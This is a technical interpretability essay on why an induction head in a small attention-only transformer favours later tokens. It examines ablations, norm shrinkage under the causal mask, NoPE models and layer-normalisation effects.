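The experiment on induction strength described earlier tested for this compression by measuring both [B] and tokens whose output vectors resemble that of [B]. The log-odds of these similar tokens also rose, by an amount roughly halfway between the rise for [B] and the rise for random tokens. So the head passes on something close to [B], but not an exact copy. Induction strength also varied about as much with the choice of [A] as with the choice of [B], which suggests that matching is as uneven as copying.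 In a single sequence with two competing matches, the particular tokens may well matter more than a small positional bias.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an induction head's behaviour the textbook circuit accounts for. They studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and shortformer embeddings. It has one clear previous-token head and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6.

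Their method, path patching, feeds the real text through the connections that matter under a hypothesis and unrelated text through all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss on each token should not change. On their scale, 100% means no change, and 0% means the loss changes as much as it does when unrelated text is fed through both induction heads.

The textbook circuit scored 28.2%. It allows the induction heads to take their queries and values directly from the token embeddings, and their keys only from the previous-token head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added connections in three steps:

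- Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it. Including these copies, and letting every first-layer head pass on the previous token to the keys, raised the score to 48.6%.
- Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One first-layer head, 0.6, spreads its attention over several recent tokens much as L0H0 does, so this kind of head is not peculiar to the model Farrell studied.
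- Head 1.5 also makes earlier tokens more likely to recur when nothing matches, apparently favouring tokens that often repeat in ordinary text. Allowing for this "parroting" raised the score to 73.5%.

An earlier Redwood analysis of a model with the same design used causal scrubbing, a more general method in the same family as path patching, on tokens where induction is especially useful. The textbook circuit recovered 35% of the loss, and a much expanded version recovered 89%. These figures are not directly comparable with the path-patching results because they use average loss, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. The analysis also found that the previous-token head's attention does not depend on position alone. The head attends from the "ve" in "I've" to the "I", skipping the apostrophe, and it attends from a full stop to itself more than usual.

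The record at each position is less tidy on real text than on random tokens, and the head reads much more than that record. These results don't show whether the head treats early and late matches alike. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues swap tokens but keep every positional embedding in place, so they leave positional embeddings out of their hypotheses. An induction head with a strong preference for later tokens could score as well on their scale as one with no preference.

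## What still marks position when the positional embeddings are removed?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept every positional embedding in place. In *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, Farrell removes them all and finds that L1H6 still attends more to later tokens than to earlier ones. The likely cause is the causal mask, which lets a first-layer head at a later position average over more tokens. An average of unrelated vectors gets shorter as more vectors go into it.

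### Farrell's ablations

Farrell used the 48-token random sequences described earlier and removed the positional embeddings from the whole model, so the residual stream at each position began with only the token's embedding. The average attention of L1H6 still rose towards the end of the sequence.

Farrell then ablated first-layer heads by setting their outputs to zero. The post plots the case where L0H1 is the only first-layer head left. The curve is less smooth than the full model's, but it still rises. Farrell reports the same trend after zeroing "almost any 7 of the 8" heads.

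With only L0H1 left, L1H6 can read only the token's embedding and the output of L0H1 at each position. The embeddings carry no information about position, because the tokens are random. The ablation also removes L0H4, which, according to Farrell, writes positional information into the stream in the normal model. So the tilt has to come through L0H1, and the only thing that differs systematically between positions for L0H1 is how many tokens the mask allows it to attend to.

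Zeroing all eight first-layer heads would be a useful control, but the post does not report it. Every key in the second layer would then depend only on its own token, so the average attention in any row would have to be flat, apart from BOS and the current token. If the average still rose, something other than those heads would be causing the rise.

### Why an average gets shorter

Suppose a head attends equally to $n$ tokens whose value vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ all have length $\ell$. The squared length of their average is

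$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\right|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_i |v_i|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j\right)$$

The first sum is $n\ell^2$. If the values are independent and have no preferred direction, the dot products in the second sum average out to zero. That leaves $\ell^2/n$, so the typical length is $\ell/\sqrt{n}$.

Farrell compares position 2, where a head averages two vectors, with position 50, where it averages fifty. The weight on each vector falls by a factor of 25, from 1/2 to 1/50. But the sum of fifty unrelated vectors is about five times as long as the sum of two, so the output at position 50 is a fifth as long. (If one counts both BOS and the current token, the numbers are 3 and 51, and the ratio is closer to a quarter.)

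The output shrinks less if the values have something in common. A learned bias added to every value, for example, passes through the average unchanged. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between the values of two different tokens, the squared length becomes

$$\ell^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

and the length never falls below $\ell\sqrt{c}$, however many tokens the head averages.

Strong self-attention has a similar effect. If a head puts a share $a$ of its attention on the current token and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$, and the values are unrelated, the squared length is

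$$\ell^2\left(a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{n-1}\right)$$

The table gives the output's length as a fraction of $\ell$.

| Case | Average of 2 tokens | Average of 50 tokens | Second length divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated values, equal attention | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Average similarity of 0.1, equal attention | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Average similarity of 0.5, equal attention | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
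| Unrelated values, half the attention on the current token | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated values, 90% of the attention on the current token | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The last two rows show why Farrell finds the effect much weaker in L0H7, which attends strongly to the current token. The outputs of other heads may also shrink less than expected, because the second row shows that even a slight similarity between values more than doubles the length that remains at fifty tokens. Farrell qualifies the explanation with "I think!" and does not report the lengths of any head's outputs, so we don't know how much the output of L0H1 actually shrinks.

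Repeated tokens also make values similar. If two tokens drawn at random from a text match 1% of the time, $c$ is at least about 0.01, and the length levels off at about a tenth of $\ell$. This hardly matters for 48 tokens, but it does for a thousand, where unrelated values would give a length of about a thirtieth of $\ell$.

According to Farrell, outputs shrink like this in seven of the eight first-layer heads. That number is probably too high for the intact model. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* shows that L0H3 divides its attention mainly between the previous token and BOS, and that L0H0 averages over the last four or five tokens. After the first few positions, neither head averages over more tokens as the sequence gets longer.

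L0H3 is an unlikely source of the tilt even without positional embeddings, because it then puts nearly all its attention on BOS and its output should be almost the same vector at every position. The share on BOS must fall a little as the number of other tokens grows, which is a different kind of positional cue. If norm shrinkage explains the tilt, the tilt should be weak or absent when L0H3 or L0H7 is the only head left. Farrell writes "almost any", which allows for such exceptions, but does not name them.

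### Models trained without positional embeddings

Research on NoPE models, which never had positional embeddings, also points to the causal mask. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares the perplexity of NoPE models with that of otherwise identical models that received positions explicitly. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts the next token. On an excerpt of the Pile, a large collection of English text, the NoPE model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 13.10. The version with learned positional embeddings scored 13.05, and the best version, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, scored 12.51.

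The NoPE model came last in every comparison, though usually by a small margin. Its gap to the best method fell from 2.2 points at 125 million parameters to 0.6 at 1.3 billion. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) also finds that a model with rotary embeddings stays ahead of a NoPE model throughout training, and argues that positional information develops only slowly in NoPE models. Explicit positional information therefore helps, but a causal language model can work without it.

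To test whether their NoPE model had learned positional information, Haviv and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict something from a model's internal state. Each probe received the residual stream at one token after a given layer and predicted which of the 1,024 positions the token was at. After the first layer, probes did no better than chance. Within four layers they could estimate the position, and by the middle of the network they were about as accurate as probes on the model with learned positional embeddings. Their predictions were more accurate near the start of a sequence than near the end.

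The NoPE model also used its information about token order to make predictions. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before the one to be predicted, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

"Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information" conjectures that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. It tests this with masked language models, which fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions. Without positional information, the masked model had a much worse perplexity, 147.18, compared with 4.06 for one with learned positional embeddings. This supports the conjecture but does not show how the mask conveys a position.

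The probe found no positional information after the first layer, which is awkward for Farrell's account because L1H6 can read only from that layer in a two-layer model. But the probe has to estimate a position from a single token, whereas Farrell averages attention over many random sequences, which can reveal a trend far too faint to locate any one token.

### The same effect before training

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) show that the causal mask produces a positional signal even before training. They calculate the variance of the first attention layer's output at position $m$ in a causal transformer with random weights and no positional embeddings. Positions are counted from 1, so $m$ is also the number of tokens that attention averages over at that position. The width of the residual stream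 is $d$, and the standard deviation of the random weights is $\sigma$.

The calculation has four steps:

1. After layer normalisation, each coordinate of the input has a variance of 1.
2. The value matrix adds up $d$ of these coordinates, each multiplied by a random weight, so each coordinate of a value has variance $d\sigma^2$.
3. Averaging $m$ independent values divides the variance by $m$.
4. The output matrix again adds up $d$ randomly weighted coordinates, which multiplies the variance by another $d\sigma^2$.

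The output $o_m$ therefore has a mean of zero and the covariance matrix

$$\mathrm{Cov}(o_m) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, meaning that all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The squared length is the sum of the squared coordinates, so it falls as $1/m$ and the length falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$. This is Farrell's averaging effect, derived for a whole attention layer.

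The result assumes that the inputs are independent random vectors, that the weights are independent with a mean of zero, and that attention is nearly uniform, which holds when the weights are small. In Chi and colleagues' GPT-sized example, with $d = 768$, twelve heads and $\sigma = 0.02$, the attention scores have a variance of only about 0.008, so most attention weights are within about 10% of an equal share. In simulations with $\sigma$ ten times as large, the variance of the attention output no longer follows the formula closely, but it still falls with position.

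The signal survives the next layer normalisation because, as explained earlier, normalisation preserves the relative sizes of the embedding and the attention output. The embedding has variance $\sigma^2$ at every position, while the variance of the attention output falls, so the mixture changes:

$$\frac{\text{variance from attention}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{d^2\sigma^4/m}{\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4/m}$$

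With the numbers above, the attention output accounts for 99.6% of the variance at position 1, 50% at position 236 and 32% at position 512. If L1H6 reads a normalised stream, norm shrinkage affects it through this falling share. Whether a smaller share for the first-layer heads raises or lowers a token's score depends on what L1H6 responds to in a key.

Chi and colleagues tested the signal with a probe on an untrained 12-layer transformer. They froze the model's random weights, fed it random vectors in place of token embeddings, and trained only the probe, so neither learned content nor a memorised word order could help. The sequences had 512 positions, so always guessing the middle one would give an average error of 128. The probe's error was lower than that and fell as the number of layers increased.

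The formula also helps explain two of Haviv and colleagues' findings. Late positions are hard to tell apart because the variance changes by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501, whereas it halves between positions 1 and 2. Chi and colleagues suggest that probes do badly on the lowest layers because the variances there are tiny at most positions, which makes the probes hard to train.

Without a causal mask, every token in a sequence of length $L$ attends to all $L$ tokens, so each output averages $L$ values and has variance $d^2\sigma^4/L$ at every position. Training cannot make the outputs depend on position, because without a mask or positional embeddings, reordering the input tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way.

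### Does norm shrinkage survive training?

Training can break the formula's assumptions by making attention selective and values similar. To see how much of the effect remains, Chi and colleagues trained a 12-layer NoPE model with 162 million parameters on web text. In the lowest layer, attention was still close to uniform and the variance fell with position much as the formula predicts. Higher layers departed from the formula, and Chi and colleagues think this is because those layers rely more on meaning than on position.

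In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) use these departures to argue that a trained model cannot work out its tokens' positions from vector length alone. They trained six-layer NoPE models on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string of digits, with inputs of 9 to 22 tokens. They then scored how consistently the vectors' lengths followed position order, where 1 means perfect order and about 0.5 means no order.

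| Task | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Indexing | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Ordering | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The objection holds for the later layers, but the order is nearly perfect after layer 1, and L1H6 sits directly above the first layer. So for the studied model, these results support Farrell's explanation.

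However, all of these trained models had to work without positional embeddings, and they might have preserved norm shrinkage because they needed it. The studied model had positional embeddings throughout training and lost them only in the experiment. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) provide a closer comparison in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*. They switched off the positional encoding in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that Meta had trained with it, and fed the model random tokens. They then measured how much one coordinate of the first layer's attention output varied across 100 sequences of the same length.

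The standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N is the sequence length. It still fell clearly with the positional encoding switched back on, and also on real sentences. So the effect can be present even if a trained model doesn't depend on it.

Li and colleagues measured variation between sequences, and a vector common to all the values does not vary. Their result therefore confirms the $(1-c)/n$ part of the earlier formula but gives no information about $c$, so a head's output could follow their law exactly and still hardly shrink.

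### Neighbouring outputs are also more alike

Zuo and colleagues propose a second way in which the mask can mark position. A head's outputs at neighbouring positions average nearly the same value vectors, so they point in nearly the same direction. If attention is equal and the value vectors are unrelated, an output that averages the first $m$ tokens and a later one that averages the first $n$ have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{m/n}$. The output that averages 48 tokens has a similarity of 0.99 with the output one position earlier, 0.71 with the one that averages 24 tokens, and 0.25 with the one that averages three.

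In the NoPE models that Zuo and colleagues trained, outputs at nearby positions were usually more similar than outputs at distant positions, at every layer. A probe given only these similarities generally predicted position better than one given only the variance of each vector. The pattern appeared even in untrained models after one layer of causal attention, but not in models without a causal mask.

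This matters for the experiment with L0H1 alone because L0H1 writes to every position, including the final one. L1H6's query therefore contains an average of all 48 tokens, and the averages in later keys resemble it more closely than those in earlier keys. L1H6's attention might depend on that resemblance, on the length of L0H1's output, or on both.

One way to separate the effect of the overlap from that of the lengths of L0H1's outputs would be to take the query from a different random sequence of the same length and keep the keys unchanged. The two sequences would share only the BOS token, so nearly all the overlap would disappear, while the output lengths would stay the same. Any remaining tilt would have to come from the output lengths.

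Both signals fade in long sequences. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, point out that when attention is spread equally, the output at position 1,000 shares 99% of its terms with the output ten positions earlier. In their untrained models, ordinary causal attention produced outputs so alike far into an 8,000-token sequence that most distances were indistinguishable. Norm shrinkage also weakens, since an output that averages 1,048 tokens is only about 2% shorter than one that averages 1,000. Farrell's 48 tokens are close to the best case for either signal.

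### What the ablations leave open

The ablations show that the mask and one ordinary head are enough to produce a tilt. They don't show how much of the tilt in the intact model comes from this source, and Farrell compares the direction of the curves but not their slopes. The intact model also has positional embeddings and L0H4's positional output, either of which could strengthen or weaken the tilt.

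Removing the positional embeddings also removes another difference in vector length. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows that these embeddings are longest at the earliest positions. If the model uses layer normalisation, the token embeddings there end up smaller after rescaling, so the first-layer heads receive a weaker token signal from early positions. The ablated model lacks this effect, and nobody has measured how it affects L1H6.

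Zeroing heads puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant head can disturb later components that read from the same residual stream.

Removing the other seven heads could easily exaggerate the tilt, because normalisation then scales up L0H1's output. Suppose the embedding has length 1, each of the eight heads adds a vector of length 0.5, and all nine vectors are at right angles to one another. After the sum is normalised to length 1, L0H1's contribution has length 0.29 with all eight heads present and 0.45 with the other seven removed. Any positional signal in it would then reach L1H6 about 1.5 times as strong.

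Replacing each head's output with its average, as suggested earlier for L0H0, reduces the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). For a question about position, the average has to cover all positions as well as all sequences, because a separate average for each position would restore some of the positional information the ablation is meant to remove.

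Ablation results also depend on how the researcher zeroes a head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the common mistake of zeroing part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together. On a copying task, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated (0.057) with those from a correct ablation. Farrell probably avoided this mistake, because the post discusses each head's average of value vectors, which exists only before the mixing.

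The most important limit of the ablations is that they don't show whether L1H6 prefers the later of two matches, the question that began these experiments. They used random tokens with nothing to match, so they show a tilt only in baseline attention. The same ablations could not test sequences with two matches either. Without positional embeddings, L0H3 no longer records the previous token, and Farrell zeroed that head anyway in the plotted case, so L1H6 probably cannot find a match at all. Farrell also says it is unclear how much the tilt affects more complex sequences.

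A more selective ablation could test whether the later match still gets more attention than the earlier one. Farrell could let L0H3 keep its normal input, including the positional embeddings, and give every other head only the token embeddings. L0H3 would still write the records that L1H6 needs, but most other explicit positional information would be gone. Farrell could then run the sequences with [A][B] and [A][C] through this model, keeping both pairs well away from the final [A].

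## Why would later tokens receive more attention rather than less?

Norm shrinkage explains how a first-layer head can leave a trace of position in the residual stream, but not why L1H6 then attends more to later tokens. If the output of L0H1 is long at position 2 and short at position 40, L1H6 could just as well attend more to position 2, and Farrell does not say why the opposite happens.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses the same shrinkage to explain a preference for the start of the text. Before training, the first token's output varies far more than any other token's, and the paper suggests that the model learns to use the first token as a stable reference point. That would help explain why trained models pay so much attention to it. This is only a hypothesis, but it shows that shrinkage could be used to explain a preference for either earlier or later tokens.

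In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that layer normalisation turns norm shrinkage into higher attention scores for later tokens in a two-layer model with no learned weights.

### A model with no learned weights

The model has a causal mask but no positional embeddings or feed-forward layers. Queries, keys and values are the normalised vectors in the stream, so the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their normalised vectors. The calculation is easiest to follow in the first version of the paper, where normalisation scales every vector to length 1.

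Take token embeddings $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of length 1 that are unrelated to one another, and count positions from 1. In the first layer, the token at position $j$ has a score of 1 with itself and about 0 with each of the $j-1$ tokens before it. The softmax therefore gives it a weight of $e/(e+j-1)$ on itself and $1/(e+j-1)$ on each earlier token. The layer adds this weighted average to the original embedding, which gives

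$$x_j' = \frac{(2e+j-1)\,x_j + \sum_{k<j} x_k}{e+j-1}$$

Now take a query at position $i$ and a key at an earlier position $j$. The query's vector contains every earlier token with the same small weight, $1/(e+i-1)$. The key's weights always add up to 2, because the original embedding contributes 1 and the average contributes another 1. So the dot product is

$$g(i) = x_i' \cdot x_j' = \frac{2}{e+i-1}$$

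and $j$ has dropped out. Before normalisation, the query overlaps equally with every earlier key.

The lengths of the keys do depend on $j$:

$$h(j)^2 = |x_j'|^2 = \frac{(2e+j-1)^2 + (j-1)}{(e+j-1)^2}$$

The length $h(j)$ is 2 at position 1 and falls towards 1. The second layer normalises both vectors before it compares them, which divides the dot product by both lengths:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{g(i)}{h(i)\,h(j)}$$

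Within one row of attention, $i$ is fixed, so only $h(j)$ matters. Because $h(j)$ decreases as $j$ increases, later tokens get higher scores. Normalisation scales the shorter, later keys up to the same length as the early ones, and their overlap with the query grows by the same factor. Kim and colleagues prove that $h(j)$ also decreases when the embeddings are similar, as long as they are not identical.

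The table gives the scores for a query at position 50. The last column shows how much of the total rise between the first key and the 49th has already happened.

| Key position $j$ | Length $h(j)$ | Score | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.018 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.025 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.029 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 0.032 | 85% |
| 30 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 93% |
| 49 | 1.06 | 0.034 | 100% |

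The effect is tiny. A difference of 0.016 in the score gives the 49th key only 1.6% more attention than the first. The current token, which scores 1 with itself, gets about 2.6 times as much as either. To give the 49th key 20% more attention than the first, learned weights would have to multiply the scores by about 11. The tilt also weakens later in a text, because $g(i)$ falls. For a query at position 500, the whole rise is about an eighth as large.

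In this calculation, two thirds of the rise comes within the first ten keys. Farrell describes a noisy upward trend over 48 tokens. That trend fits the calculation if the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, but if it climbs at a roughly constant rate, something else must be adding to the rise. The averages behind the plot would show which shape is right.

### Why similar embeddings strengthen the tilt

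The published calculation is closer to a real transformer in its scaling. Layer normalisation scales a vector to a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ rather than 1, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and attention then divides the dot product by $\sqrt{d}$. Kim and colleagues simulated this version with ten random 64-dimensional vectors and averaged the scores over 100,000 runs.

Unexpectedly, the tilt toward later tokens almost disappeared. With 64 dimensions, a token's score with itself is 8, so in the first layer it attends to itself about 3,000 times as strongly as to any other token. The layer therefore does very little averaging, and the vectors hardly shrink. The formula still gives later keys a higher score, but for a query at position 10, the scores of the first and ninth keys differ by less than 0.00001.

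The tilt returned when the embeddings shared a component. Kim and colleagues set the average cosine similarity between embeddings to $\alpha = 0.5$, because the embeddings of trained language models also tend to point in similar directions. Scores rose steadily towards later keys from the second layer on.

By the same algebra, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the ninth key scores about 0.28 higher than the first, so it receives about a third more attention. The change has two causes. A token now attends to itself only about 55 times as strongly as to each of the others, so the first layer averages more. The shared component also gives the query a large overlap with every key, so dividing by $h(j)$ changes the scores more.

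Adding the original embedding back to the stream after the first layer, as real transformers do, weakened the tilt toward later tokens but did not remove it. Without layer normalisation, the second layer's scores were the same for all earlier tokens, and in deeper layers the scores concentrated on the first few tokens.

These results are mostly encouraging for the studied model. Farrell reports strong self-attention only in L0H7, so the condition that flattened the simulation probably does not apply. But the explanation now depends on layer normalisation, and nobody has confirmed that this model uses it. A quick check of the `normalization_type` entry in the model's configuration would show whether it does.

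### Does the pattern appear in a trained model?

In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues also tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter NoPE model. They fed it 1,000 samples of web text and tracked the dot products between positions through every step of the first layer.

After attention, the dot product of each position's vector with itself was smaller at later positions (norm shrinkage). The dot products between different positions stayed nearly uniform, as $g(i)$ predicts. Adding the original stream back changed little. After the next layer normalisation, the dot products rose steadily towards later keys, a tilt that the theory predicts at this step.

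Then the feed-forward layer reversed the pattern, giving later keys lower values. The layer normalisation after it reversed the pattern again, and the second layer's attention scores rose towards later keys, as predicted. Kim and colleagues leave feed-forward layers out of their theory and cannot explain either reversal.

One possible explanation is that the feed-forward layer makes the vectors at early positions much longer. A dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the early vectors were long enough, the dot products would be smaller for later keys even though the cosines were larger. Normalisation would remove the differences in length, so the dot products would then increase with the cosines. *Transformers Are Born Biased* notes that trained models often develop exceptionally long vectors at the first token. Plotting the vectors'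 lengths before and after the feed-forward layer would test this explanation.

An attention-only transformer has no feed-forward layers, so the puzzle does not affect L1H6. That head's input corresponds to the step where the trained model agreed with the theory.

Kim and colleagues also looked at Llama-3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, three language models trained with explicit positions, in the form of rotary embeddings. Rotary embeddings on their own treat all pairs of tokens at the same distance alike, so the researchers subtracted the average for all pairs at that distance from each score and checked whether anything was left.

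From the second layer on, a pattern remained, strongest at the first few keys. It produced differences of up to about 1 in either direction, compared with up to about 10 for the scores themselves. A difference of 1 multiplies a token's attention by 2.7, so the effect is substantial. But heavy attention to the first token could leave a similar pattern, and the averages combine all heads. The result shows that trained models with explicit positions still have some other positional signal in their scores, but not that a typical head uses it to favour later tokens.

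### Nearby tokens share most of their past

Zuo and colleagues address the question using the overlap between averages. For equally weighted averages of unrelated values, the cosine similarity given earlier, $\sqrt{j/i}$ for a key at $j$ and a query at $i$, rises with $j$.

The dot product, however, does not. The two averages share $j$ tokens, each with weight $1/j$ in the key and $1/i$ in the query. If the value vectors have length $\ell$, the dot product is

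$$j \cdot \frac{1}{j} \cdot \frac{1}{i} \cdot \ell^2 = \frac{\ell^2}{i}$$

for every key. A later key shares more tokens with the query but gives each of them less weight, and the two effects cancel.

To argue for their pattern, Zuo and colleagues keep the earlier of two vectors fixed, move the later one further away, and show that the dot product falls. In attention, however, the later vector is the query, which is fixed while the keys vary. With equal averaging, every key then has the same dot product with the query, and nearer keys score higher only because of normalisation.

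The two accounts therefore describe one mechanism. The formula for $S_{ij}$ becomes $\sqrt{j/i}$ if the first layer attends equally to all tokens and does not add the original embedding back. In the studied model, the stream contains both the embedding and the averages, so its tilt should have a shape between the two. For a query at position 50, pure averages produce 36% of the rise by the tenth key, compared with 67% in the table above. A long, gradual slope in Farrell's plot would therefore suggest that L1H6 compares the averages themselves.

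Zuo and colleagues argue that similarity carries more positional information than vector length. Their evidence is strong for deep models and weaker for the layer that L1H6 reads. They scored similarity on the same scale as the vector lengths discussed earlier. Averaged over the four trained tasks, similarity scored 0.89 after the first layer and length scored 0.95. After the sixth layer, similarity scored 0.82 and length about 0.6. In one example of the digit-reversal task, the lengths in the last layer followed the reverse order.

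The probe results mentioned earlier favour similarity more clearly. Zuo and colleagues trained each probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on sequences of the digits 0 to 4, so it could not succeed by memorising particular tokens. In untrained models, probes did even worse with the full vector than with its length. This makes sense if a token's position shows up in how its vector relates to others, and not in any fixed direction that a probe could learn.

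The similarity pattern also depends on heads that spread their attention widely. When Zuo and colleagues initialized a model with random weights ten times the usual size, its score after the first layer was 0.55, close to chance. Large weights make attention selective, and two selective heads can attend to quite different tokens even at neighbouring positions. The tilt in L1H6 is therefore, again, more likely to come from the broad averaging heads than from L0H3 or L0H7.

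### Learned weights can reverse the direction

The models above compare every vector with every other without transforming them first. A trained head first multiplies the vectors by its query and key matrices, which can turn a positive overlap into a negative score. None of the papers works out how this affects the tilt. The argument below extends their algebra, and nobody has tested it on L1H6.

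The cancellation also holds with learned matrices. Suppose one first-layer head averages equally over random tokens. Each token that the query and the key share adds an amount to the score that depends on the matrices but, on average, not on the token's position. There are $j$ such tokens, each with a weight of $1/(ij)$, so $j$ still drops out. Before normalisation, the average score is therefore the same number $c$ for every key in the row. After normalisation, it is roughly $c/h(j)$.

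The direction of the tilt then depends on the sign of $c$. Dividing by a shrinking length moves the average score further from zero, so later tokens get more attention if the score is positive and less if it is negative.

For example, suppose the embedding has length 1 and the head's output has length 0.5 when it contains a single token. Their sum then has length 1.12, which falls to about 1.00 once the head averages over 48 tokens. Dividing by these lengths turns an average score of 2 into 1.79 for the early token and 1.99 for the late one, which gives the late token 23% more attention. An average score of −2 gives the late token 19% less. These numbers are invented, but a difference of this size would be large enough to see, and the architecture doesn't determine its direction.

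This suggests an explanation for a striking feature of Farrell's ablations, which is that the tilt went upwards whichever head was left, with few exceptions. If each head determined the sign separately, one would expect some of them to produce a downward slope. But every ablated model still contained the token embeddings. If L1H6 gives ordinary embeddings a positive score on average, then any head whose output shrinks will make later tokens score higher, because it changes only the length by which the model divides. Running L1H6 on embeddings alone and averaging its scores before the softmax would show whether this number is positive. (A bias added to the keys after normalisation does not count, because it raises every score in the row equally.)

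The heads that L1H6 uses to compare contexts probably also increase attention to later tokens. Farrell's experiments with longer patterns suggest that similar surroundings raise a token's score, so tokens that appear in both averages should raise the score too. That gives a positive $c$ for L0H0 at least, though L0H0's window is too short to affect most of a 48-token sequence.

The BOS token is the same in every sequence, so its contribution does not average out. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far gives BOS half its attention at position 1, 9% at position 10, and only 2% at position 47. Whatever the head copies from BOS therefore gets weaker at later positions. If this copied material raises L1H6's attention scores, early tokens receive more attention, and if it lowers them, later tokens do.

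This change may extend beyond the first few tokens. If BOS scores 3 higher than ordinary tokens, quite plausible for a head with no better target, its share of attention is 95% at position 1, 67% at position 10 and 30% at position 47, so more of the decline comes after position 10 than before it. A falling BOS share could therefore produce a long slope over 48 tokens more easily than norm shrinkage can. Farrell's ablations kept BOS, so they do not distinguish between these explanations. Masking BOS only in L0H1, while leaving it in the sequence, would distinguish between them.

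Random variation in the scores can produce a tilt of its own. Because weights grow exponentially with scores, a high score raises the average by more than an equally low one reduces it. If scores at some position follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average exponential is

$$e^{m + s^2/2}$$

so positions with noisier scores get more attention on average, even if the mean score is the same everywhere.

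If the noise comes from the first-layer averages, it is largest at the start, where those averages contain few tokens. With a standard deviation of 0.5 at an early position and almost none at a late one, the early token gets about 13% more attention. This effect is several times as large as the one in Kim and colleagues' simplest model, and in the opposite direction. Farrell's plot would slope upwards only if the mean score rose enough to outweigh this effect.

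But the noise can also come from the token's own embedding. As the head's output shrinks, the embedding makes up more of the normalised vector, so this part of the noise is larger at later positions and favours later tokens. The average attention could then rise even though the average score did not. Farrell averages the weights after the softmax, which mixes the effect of the noise with any change in the average score. Averaging the scores before the softmax would separate the two, and the same runs contain those scores.

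Trained heads do differ in direction, as the induction heads that Saanum and Schulz examined show.

### Why the causal mask also favours early tokens

Wu and colleagues conclude that causal masking biases a transformer towards earlier tokens, and that the bias grows with every layer. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two groups measure different things. Kim and colleagues compare the scores within one head, while Wu and colleagues trace how much of a token's final vector derives from each input token, directly or through other tokens.

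They calculate this by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers together, and prove that the first token's influence on every position approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector takes in nothing from the other tokens. Every later token gives at least a little attention to the first one, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Each layer therefore shifts some influence to the first token and none away from it.

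With two layers of equal averaging, tokens can receive equal attention but have unequal influence. The token at position 50 gives each of the 50 available tokens 2% of its attention in the second layer, but the vectors it attends to are already averages from the first layer. Token 1 is in all 50 of those averages, while token 49 is in only two. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for this influence, where $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the sequence length. The influence is the same for every $x$ after one layer, but proportional to $\ln(1/x)$ after two, so it grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

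The last column of the table accounts for the residual stream, on the assumption that each layer keeps half of a token's vector and replaces the other half with the average.

| Token | Attention from token 50 in the second layer | Influence on token 50 after two layers | The same, if each layer keeps half the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 2% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
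| 49 | 2% | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.04% | 26% |

Without a residual stream, token 1 has over 100 times the influence of token 49, although the second layer attends to both equally. Shifting the second layer's attention a few per cent towards later tokens would hardly change that ratio. So L1H6 can attend more to later tokens while early tokens still have more influence overall.

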